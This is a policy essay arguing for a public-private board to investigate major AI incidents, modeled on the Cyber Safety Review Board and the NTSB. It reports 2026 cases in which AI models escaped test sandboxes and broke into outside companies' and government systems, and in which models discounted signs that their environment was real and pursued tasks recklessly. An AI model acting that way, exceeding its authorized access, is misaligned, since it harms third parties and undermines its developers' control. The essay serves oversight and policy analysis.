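# A Cyber Safety Review Board for AI: Proposals for a Public-Private Body to Investigate Major AI Incidents

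## What the Cyber Safety Review Board was and what it did

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was a panel of U.S. government officials and private security experts that investigated major cyber incidents from 2022 until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed its members. Some lawmakers and policy researchers now want a similar body for incidents in which an AI system's behavior or failure caused, or could have caused, serious harm. The idea gained ground in 2026, after AI models run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others broke into outside organizations' systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies largely control both the investigation of such incidents and what the public learns about them, and that Senator Ed Markey has introduced a bill to create a federal board that would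 investigate independently. The CSRB is the nearest precedent for such a board in cybersecurity. In its best-known case, it checked a large technology company's account of its own failure against other evidence and published the result.

### How the board worked

The board's legal basis was section 5 of Executive Order 14028, which President Joe Biden signed on May 12, 2021. Five months earlier, investigators had discovered that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to enter federal agencies. The order mostly set new security requirements for agencies and their suppliers, but it also committed the government to "carefully examine what occurred during any major cyber incident and apply lessons learned," which was to be the board's job. Section 5 assigned the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it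 never did.

Under the order, the Secretary of Homeland Security set up the board in consultation with the Attorney General. Its members included representatives of the Defense and Justice Departments, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian networks. Other federal officials also served on it, including the National Cyber Director and the Federal Chief Information Security Officer, and the remaining members came from the private sector. Either the chair or the deputy chair had to be a federal official, and the other had to be a private-sector member.

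DHS announced the board's launch in its *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board*, published in the Federal Register on February 3, 2022. The board started with 15 members, according to ITPro's *DHS establishes the nation's first Cyber Safety Review Board*. SC Magazine's *DHS establishes review board for cyber incidents affecting the federal government* lists among them National Cyber Director Chris Inglis, NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris and Wendi Whitmore, an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A later roster, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, lists DHS under secretary Robert Silvers as chair and Heather Adkins, a vice president for security engineering at Google, as deputy chair. Membership changed from time to time. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety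 Review Board membership* covers a May 2024 reshuffle that involved, among others, Chris Krebs, CISA's first director.

Private members kept their outside jobs while they served. The board therefore included people who defend large networks for a living, but some of them worked for competitors of the companies under review. In Senate testimony, Trey Herr (2024) of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that one goal of a review board's design should be independence from the conflicts of interest of both industry and government.

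The board did not pick its own cases. The Secretary of Homeland Security could convene it at any time, the president could direct a review through the national security adviser, and the order also called for a review whenever an incident was serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group. In practice, the secretary assigned the cases. CISA provided administrative support and, according to an official question-and-answer sheet, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the secretary had also delegated to its director the power to appoint the board's standing members. CISA was itself a member, and it could also be a witness because it often helps respond to the incidents that such a board reviews.

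Neither section 5 nor the statute behind it gave the board subpoena power, the legal authority to compel people to testify or hand over documents. DHS asked Congress for that power in a 2023 draft bill, without success. The board could ask for interviews and records, but companies could refuse. It also could not fine anyone or order a repair, so its recommendations were not binding. It could offer confidentiality in return for cooperation. Section 5 required it to protect confidential business and law-enforcement information, and a large share of the footnotes in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) give the source of a fact only as "Anonymized."

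### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board completed three reviews in just under three years.

| Review | Published | Consulted | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log4j | July 2022 | Nearly 80 organizations and individuals | 19 |
| Lapsus$ | August 2023 | Nearly 40 organizations and individuals | 10 |
| Microsoft Exchange Online | April 2024 | 20 organizations and individual experts | 25 |

Log4j is a free, volunteer-maintained component that a great many Java programs use to log their activity. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an attacker could make Log4j fetch and run malicious code. The attacker only had to get a particular string of text into the log, which on some systems could be done by typing it into a login box. In its July 2022 report the board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade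 or longer, partly because many organizations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j. One cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw.

The damage, though, seemed smaller than many experts had feared. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, but it was cautious about this finding because reporting was largely voluntary and nobody kept an authoritative count of attacks. To improve software security in general, it recommended that organizations keep an inventory of what their programs contain and that government and industry put more money into securing open-source projects.

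The second review concerned Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and other well-defended companies in 2021 and 2022. The board found that the group relied mainly on cheap, well-known techniques. One was the SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move a victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, so that login codes sent by text message go to the attacker. The board advised companies to stop using text-message codes and move toward logins without passwords. It also wanted federal regulators to press phone carriers harder on SIM swaps, and suggested that Congress look at programs to steer young people away from cybercrime.

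Both reports addressed their advice to whole industries and neither focused on one company, which probably made it easier to get cooperation. The third case was a much harder test because it concerned the conduct of a single firm, on which the federal government depended.

### The Microsoft review

On August 11, 2023, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas assigned the board to review an intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. In May and June of that year, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators tie to the Chinese government had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

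Storm-0558 got in with forged credentials. When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a cryptographic key so that the mail servers can trust it. The hackers had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which let them make their own tokens. The key still worked because Microsoft had fallen behind on its plan to retire it in March 2021. Later that year, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to its manual process for doing so. It had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old. A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, but a flaw in the way Exchange Online checked tokens allowed it to. With both the key and the flaw, the hackers could enter essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

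The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15 and 16, but Microsoft had not. The department paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its security staff had built a custom alert using that log. Few if any other victims had the same license. When the Commerce Department asked for records, Microsoft could turn on the fuller logging only from that day forward, so Commerce could not see most of what the hackers had already done. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent its first two days collecting phones and other devices from victims because of a theory, based on Microsoft's early advice, that proved wrong.

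The board assembled this account without compelling anyone to cooperate. Starting in November 2023, Microsoft briefed the board in person and by video, made written submissions and answered follow-up questions. The company described how it had managed its keys and the 46 hypotheses its staff had drawn up about the theft, which included a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It also described an earlier intrusion, in 2021, when Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer who had joined Microsoft in an acquisition. Silvers signed the report with Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike. Alperovitch took the place of the deputy chair, Adkins, on this review; her employer, Google, sells competing email and cloud services. The two men thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation" and wrote that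 they believed it had answered every question as well as it could.

The board also interviewed other large cloud providers about their practices and concluded that these competitors had security controls that Microsoft lacked. This comparison was one of the main grounds for its verdict, and Microsoft was not in a good position to make it in its own inquiry.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's questioning had its most visible effect on a Microsoft blog post. In the post, published on September 6, 2023, Microsoft said the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its system fails. The company realized soon afterward that this was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but left the post unchanged. The board kept asking when Microsoft would correct it. On March 5, 2024, Microsoft replied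 in writing that it intended to publish a correction "in the near future," and it did so on March 12, eight days before the date on the board's report. By then customers had had the mistaken explanation for six months, four of them after Microsoft had admitted the error to the board. The board attributed the correction to its repeated questions, which the dates make plausible.

The board never learned how or when Storm-0558 got the key, and Microsoft still did not know nine months after discovering the intrusion. The company suspected a link to the 2021 break-in, because that was the only other time it knew the group had been inside its network, but it had no direct evidence of one. It had no logs of anyone removing the key. It was unclear whether the hackers had taken other keys. The start date of the intrusion was also uncertain, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. More legal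 power might not have helped the board. By the board's account, Microsoft was not withholding information. The evidence either no longer existed or had not been found.

The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It wanted the company's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines, and to consider holding back new features until security had improved. It also recommended that all cloud companies give customers a basic level of logging at no extra charge, and that they be more open about incidents and vulnerabilities even where no law requires it. Finally, it asked the government to set up special reviews for when something goes badly wrong with a cloud service already approved for federal use.

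It is harder to say how much changed because of the report. Microsoft promised in July 2023, before the board had the case, to make more logs available for free. It launched its main security program, the Secure Future Initiative, that November, during the review. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, written a few days after the report came out, Joyce (2024), who took part in the review, said he had seen the company make a significant effort to clear out outdated technology and improve its basic security. This suggests that some of the work was well along before the board published its advice.

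But Microsoft later went further. In May 2024 it expanded the initiative to include the board's recommendations and tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and was acting on the 16 recommendations that applied to it. The board's report was not the only reason, since Microsoft was also under pressure from others, including angry federal customers. Still, Microsoft had no legal duty to respond, and it answered the report publicly, point by point, within about ten weeks.

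### The end of the board

On January 20, 2025, the day of President Donald Trump's second inauguration, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on DHS advisory committees, effective immediately. This left the CSRB, one of those committees, with no members. In his memo, he described the step as part of a commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources. He did not repeal section 5 of Biden's order, and he told the departing members that they were welcome to reapply.

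When President Trump dismissed the board, it was in the middle of its fourth case, a review begun in late 2024 of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign inside American telephone and broadband networks. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), an activist newsletter strongly critical of the decision, says the hackers are believed to have had access to the communications of more than a million Americans, including presidential candidates. The board published no findings on the campaign. Toby Murray, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne, called the dismissal "a risky move" in the headline of his article (*Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*).

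There is no sign that the board has come back, and Puri still described it as disbanded on November 18, 2026. On the same day, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that members of both parties had proposed a new board for both cyber and AI incidents after a series of technology outages. Both this bill and Markey's from September would restore a review board in some form and extend its work to AI.

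## The case for an AI board on the same pattern

The current push for an AI review board began with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During internal testing, two of its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and autonomously broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the attack and said it would review the incident with Hugging Face and share the findings. The investigators were therefore the victim of the attack and the company whose models had carried it out.

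Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). By the end of September, the targets included government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

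### Who investigated

The developers mostly examined their own models and decided what to publish. One exception was another Claude incident, which testers working for the British government reported.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed its models as well as the configuration error. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These unflattering findings are some evidence that a developer can investigate itself honestly. But Anthropic also found that the models had not tried to conceal anything in these four cases, and an outsider would need the full records to check that. A company can also be wrong in good faith, as Microsoft seems to have been at first about the crash dump.

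Parts of the government have also sought information. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. His letter called both the test and OpenAI's reported failure to take mitigation measures once it discovered the attack "reckless", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the recent incidents, according to the *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). That month President Trump also launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

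The government already has some tools, and the FTC's are stronger than any the CSRB had. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, and it could close its investigation or settle without telling the public how the tests went wrong. Clayton's assessment is about AI in general. Neither is a substitute for a public account of what the incidents had in common, which a CSRB-style board, a part-time panel of officials and industry experts, would provide.

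### What a mixed panel could add

The best argument for such a board is that several developers had similar failures in one summer. Each company can examine its own tests in detail but knows much less about its competitors'. A panel could ask all of them the same questions, including who checked that the test machines were really cut off from the internet, how long staff took to notice the problem, whether they could then stop the model, and who told the victim and when. The CSRB did this kind of work in its Log4j review and when it compared Microsoft with other cloud providers.

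The main objection is that such reviews take time. The CSRB's Microsoft review took almost eight months from assignment to publication, and AI developers would probably have replaced the models in question by then. This delay is a serious problem if the board's purpose is to explain a particular model's behavior. It matters less for advice on how to isolate tests, because companies probably change their testing arrangements more slowly than their models.

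Supporters can also argue that companies will be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. The Microsoft case gives this argument some support, since the company admitted its mistake to the board months before it told its customers. The confidentiality a CSRB-style board can offer may matter even more to an AI developer than it did to Microsoft, because records of a break-in could reveal unrepaired security flaws or what an unreleased model can do.

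But that candor was voluntary, and the circumstances in AI are less favorable. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. If it were unclear whether the FTC could obtain what the companies told a review board, their lawyers would probably advise them to say little. Microsoft also had the federal government as a major customer, which gave it a reason to cooperate that some AI developers may not have.

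An AI board would also need experts from industry. Many of the people who know how to train, test and contain the most capable models work for a small number of companies, and the government would struggle to hire enough of them. The CSRB borrowed industry experts part-time and put them alongside NSA and FBI officials, who know things about attackers that companies do not.

In AI, fewer people are free of conflicts of interest. For the Microsoft review, the CSRB was able to replace its deputy chair, who came from Google, with someone from outside the big cloud companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had incidents of their own, so a joint review would raise doubts about employees of all four. The board could turn to academics, security firms and government testers, but it would lose some of the inside knowledge that a mixed panel is meant to provide. The government already has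 the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and the British testers' report shows that a government team can find an incident itself.

The remaining argument is speed. The CSRB published its first report about 14 months after President Biden ordered its creation, without new legislation. An AI version might be even faster, because Huffman dismissed the CSRB's members without repealing the order that created it. A Homeland Security Secretary could probably appoint new members and have them investigate the Hugging Face breach, since it was an intrusion into a company's systems even though an AI model carried it out.

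That route depends on a willing administration, and this one has shown little interest. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in the same month he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives, according to the September roundup by Lau and colleagues. A board that a president can create by order is also easy to end, as the dismissal of the CSRB's members in January 2025 showed. The old order also covers only cyber incidents. If an AI system gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, or shut down a factory by mistake, the CSRB would have had no clear authority to investigate. Both problems are reasons to create the board by statute, which would be slower but harder to undo.

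### How the idea developed

The idea dates to 2023, when the government was working on a review board for cyber incidents and an advisory board for AI, but had not combined the two. In April of that year DHS drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have given the CSRB a basis in statute. The president or the secretary could still have convened the board, but it could also have convened itself by a two-thirds vote, so it would no longer have depended on others for its cases. After each review it would have reported its findings, advice and recommendations, much as it already did.

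In October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which required DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board with experts from companies, universities and government. Its legal basis was the same section of the Homeland Security Act that DHS had used for the CSRB, and its membership was similarly mixed. The board was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, including how to respond to incidents, but it had no mandate to investigate them. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the same day that Huffman dismissed the members of DHS's advisory committees.

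People who wanted a review board often cited more than one model. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the CSRB in January 2024, the opening statement compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the permanent agency that investigates plane, car and rail accidents. The CSRB had a similar purpose but, unlike the NTSB, it had no full-time members and could not compel evidence. Someone who calls for "an NTSB for AI" may therefore want a much more powerful body than the CSRB, or may only want someone to investigate accidents.

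On July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let DHS order a company to take emergency action against a dangerous AI system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Congress's first responses to the breach did not focus on a review board, but preserved records would help any later investigator, since missing logs hampered the CSRB's Microsoft review.

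In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, again one from each party, followed with the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop standards and best practices for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, they complained that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models." That is very close to the complaint behind a review board, but the coalition asked instead for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and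 protection for state laws. Audits and a review board could work side by side, since these audits would examine a model before release, when there may be no accident to learn from, and a board would start its work after an accident.

Senator Markey's bill for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks followed on September 24, and news of the bipartisan bill for a joint cyber and AI board came on November 18. The next day, House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, as Smalley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. After an AI security incident, the caucus plans to gather developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers and help develop solutions. This is roughly the CSRB's mix of people, in a much less formal setting.

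### Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to set it up within NIST. Its proposed membership closely resembles the CSRB's. The Commerce and Treasury Secretaries and the heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA would each select one or more members. The Commerce Secretary would then add outside experts, including some who work with AI developers and some with no ties to them. Members would serve terms of up to three years, elect their own chair and need top-secret security clearances.

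Despite the resemblance, this board would advise on risks and would not investigate incidents. The two main duties Warner gives it are to develop a process for testing which capabilities make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and to write best practices for AI companies on matters such as cybersecurity and the risk from their own employees. The board could receive classified briefings on cyber threats, but the section that creates it gives it no way to get a developer's records. Had it existed before the July incident, it might have published advice on securing AI systems and revised that advice afterward, while OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated.

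The bill deals with incidents separately, through a public database that NIST would run using voluntary submissions and public reports. Warner had proposed a similar database in a bill announced in May 2024 (Office of Sen. Warner, 2024). The new version defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of harm, so it would include near misses. NIST's director would identify "causal factors" for each one, which is the closest the bill comes to an investigation. But the director would rely mainly on voluntary submissions, would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident, and would leave out the names of those affected unless they agreed. The database could reveal patterns across hundreds of small incidents that a board with one review a year would miss, but it would be much less likely than a board to expose errors in a company's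 account of a large incident.

Warner's proposal does include one strong legal requirement. At least 21 days before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI center access to it, including its weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. The penalty would be at least $100,000 a day. This access could reveal dangers before the public gets a model, but it might come too late to prevent an accident during the developer's own earlier testing, which is when the 2026 break-ins happened.

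### The bipartisan bill of November 2026

The bill that DiMolfetta reported on November 18 is closer to the CSRB in at least one respect, since it would create a review board for cyber incidents that also covers AI. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers. The bill followed a series of technology outages and the year's AI hacks. Outages often have no attacker, so a board that studied them would have to be good at explaining accidents, which would help it with AI cases.

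A joint board for cyber and AI incidents could avoid duplicate investigations. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was both a cyber intrusion and a failure to control an AI system, so separate boards might both have investigated it. However, cyber cases are plentiful and could take up most of a joint board's time, leaving little for AI failures that involve no hacking.

The kind of board the November bill would create depends on the board's membership and powers. Warner's proposal also creates a "board" of officials and outside experts, but that board would not investigate anything. The 2023 DHS draft is a better basis for comparison because it specifies who can convene the board and what the board must produce. If the November bill provides for part-time members who review selected incidents and publish advice, it would restore the CSRB with a wider remit and a firmer legal basis. If it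 provides for full-time members, in-house investigators and the power to compel evidence, the new board would be much closer to the NTSB.

Either way, its sponsors have little time. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors of all these proposals would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Their Senate majority will still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice, and the White House has opposed AI regulation.

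The new majority may also prefer to conduct its own investigations. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signaled plans to do so in early December, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas from their first day, a power the CSRB never had. But their hearings are often public and partisan, so a developer has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing detail there than to a panel that can keep it confidential.

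## The alternatives: a permanent investigator, or no new board

People who think a part-time panel would be too weak usually look to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, as a model. Senator Markey's bill would create a similar body for AI-driven hacks. Others see no need for a new board and would rather enforce current laws, build up incident reporting, or leave the matter to existing agencies.

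### How the NTSB works

The NTSB opened in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it independent in 1974 because an accident investigator may have to criticize the department and its regulators. Five full-time members lead the agency. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. A career staff of several hundred does most of the investigating, and the agency can subpoena witnesses and records.

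The National Transportation Safety Board publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot ground a plane or fine an airline. The Transportation Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department. By the board's own count, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

The NTSB borrows technical experts through what it calls the party system, because it does not employ an expert on every engine and cockpit. It invites organizations whose products or staff were involved in the accident, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, to supply specialists. These specialists work in groups under an NTSB investigator, who controls the evidence. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis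 and the board's five members vote on the cause.

The system was tested hard in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. Boeing joined the investigation as a party, along with the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. A month later the NTSB published preliminary findings that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing. That June, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission, and the NTSB cut off its access to the information investigators were producing. In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It never learned who had left the bolts out, because nobody had recorded the work.

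The full investigation took about 17 months, more than twice as long as the CSRB's Microsoft review, but the early report gave airlines and regulators the most important fact before the investigation ended. An AI investigator could likewise tell other developers within weeks how a model had got out of its test environment.

The party system has an obvious weakness. In a late-1990s study for the NTSB, RAND researchers warned that the companies best placed to help an investigation were often the ones facing lawsuits over the accident. Federal law eases this a little by barring the use of the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use the facts that investigators collect.

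An AI investigator would probably depend on companies even more. To rerun an incident, it would need the model, the tools the model could use and a copy of the test environment, and often only the developer has all three. In aviation, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union have different interests, so each has a reason to point out what the others omit. When a test goes wrong inside one AI company, the only other party may be the victim, who saw the attack from the outside. The agency's own engineers would therefore have to be good enough to challenge the developer's account.

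### Markey's board of investigations

Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act is the main attempt so far to design an NTSB-style investigator for AI, a permanent agency with its own technical staff and the power to compel evidence. The agency's board would have almost the same structure as the NTSB's. According to Johnson, the president would appoint its five members, with Senate confirmation, to five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The agency's staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and it could subpoena witnesses.

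The board's investigations would be no-fault, meaning they would look for causes and remedies without assigning legal blame, and would be separate from regulators' enforcement cases. The findings could still embarrass companies, as the NTSB's finding about Boeing shows. Markey complains that the public is learning about the hacks "piecemeal" from companies with "little incentive to disclose their failures."

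The board's main job would be to review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also review near misses, which in the bill are unauthorized hacks by agents that were "narrowly averted." Its other subjects would be weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.

This remit is narrower than it may seem, and several of the 2026 incidents would not clearly fall within it. Hugging Face is a private company, and lawyers could argue over whether it counts as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, but the portal belongs to a foreign government. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The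 model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. The website was a federal system, but the department said its systems were never compromised, so this may not have been a hack.

The supply-chain and oversight reviews might let the board study some of these cases anyway, but it would have much less scope to examine a failure that didn't involve hacking.

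The board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, which makes practical sense because the department's standards agency, NIST, houses the government's main civilian center for testing advanced AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Borrowing the center's testers would do the board little harm, but the board would lose much of its value if coordination let the secretary influence which cases it took or what it published.

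A permanent board might also have too little to do. The NTSB deals with well over a thousand aviation accidents a year, while there are few publicly known AI break-ins from 2026. However, a permanent investigator could be small. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents and has no power to regulate, has worked with a staff of a few dozen. Between major cases, an AI board could examine near misses, which are probably more common.

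### Who would investigate under the CSET and GovAI proposals

In March 2024, before the current wave of incidents, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) called for an independent AI incident investigation agency. The paper, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a board that would look for the root cause of each significant incident and recommend safety measures based on the evidence. The idea comes from transportation, where investigative boards already do this.

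The agency Dixon and Frase propose would cover far more than hacking. Their examples of AI incidents include an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that reportedly gave harmful diet advice, and road accidents linked to Tesla's Autopilot. The agency would cover cases that Markey's board would miss, but it would also overlap with existing investigators. As Dixon and Frase noted, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was already looking into the Tesla crashes. An agency this broad would need a high threshold for what counts as significant, or an agreement about which agency investigates first.

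Dixon and Frase wanted the agency to draw on a reporting system that combined mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from the public. They found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare had led to missing incidents and data that couldn't be compared. AI was in a worse position at the time, because its two main incident databases depended on members of the public sending in news stories, and each classified harm differently.

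*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, instead recommended changes to the reporting rules of U.S. states and the European Union. One change would require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The rules would also cover what models do during training, testing and internal use, where most of the 2026 break-ins began.

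Under a rule like this, the investigator could be a public agency or an outside organization with the right skills. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. GovAI says voluntary investigations of such incidents have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Unlike a new federal agency, METR could start within weeks. But as Johnson reported, AI companies control the scope, terms and timing of outside testers' access. A legal requirement would do more good if the government, rather than the developer, chose the investigator and set the questions.

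GovAI also proposes specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring them to plan fixes for what went wrong, with later checks that they carried them out. Neither the CSRB nor the NTSB has had the power to require fixes.

### Enforcing the laws that exist

Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri made the Republican case against new AI rules at a House Oversight Committee hearing that Johnson reported on December 2. He wanted to know where "existing laws are inadequate" before he would consider new regulation, and pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and to the laws against fraud and theft. He also worried that Congress could take two or three years to develop a rule, by which time the technology would probably look entirely different.

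Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told the committee to "put our existing laws to work." He wanted more oversight by Congress and more aggressive action from agencies such as the FTC. Chilson rejected the idea that the models had simply gone rogue. People had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs, he said, and the law can require them to take reasonable care. On this view, a hack by an AI agent is a kind of corporate carelessness that courts and regulators have long dealt with.

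Chilson is probably right about the human decisions. Anthropic, for instance, reported a configuration error. But the anti-hacking law is a poor fit because it requires intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, concluded that it may be unclear under existing law how to hold the companies responsible. Senator Hawley has suggested amending the anti-hacking law to make developers criminally liable, which would require new legislation.

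Negligence suits could fill part of the gap, but many victims would have trouble proving large losses because most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes. Such suits also often settle, and the evidence then stays private. Showing that a company was careless requires finding out who set up the test, what they knew and when they noticed the problem. A prosecutor or plaintiff would look for enough of this to win a case, but other developers need the rest too.

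Burlison's point about speed applies more strongly to a new agency than to most rules. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998. Once such a body exists, though, changes in technology need not make it obsolete, because its legal duty is to find out why accidents happen. The NTSB has worked under much the same law since 1974.

### Building incident reporting first

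Another view is that the government should find out what is going wrong before it decides who should investigate. Hoefer argues that policymakers first need a shared way to describe AI failures. With enough reports, he writes, they could see which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming events in testing rarely lead to harm. This is a good argument for collecting reports before choosing an investigator. The NTSB depends on reporting too, and aircraft operators must notify it immediately of an accident. An AI board that relied on newspapers to find its cases would start investigations late and miss many incidents.

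At present it might have to. No federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout, according to Fischer and Presta. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. The table compares the main rules and proposals, drawing on Fischer and Presta's account, Hoefer's, and PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

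| Rule or proposal | Reports go to | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | State | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | 7 days | Bill in the House |
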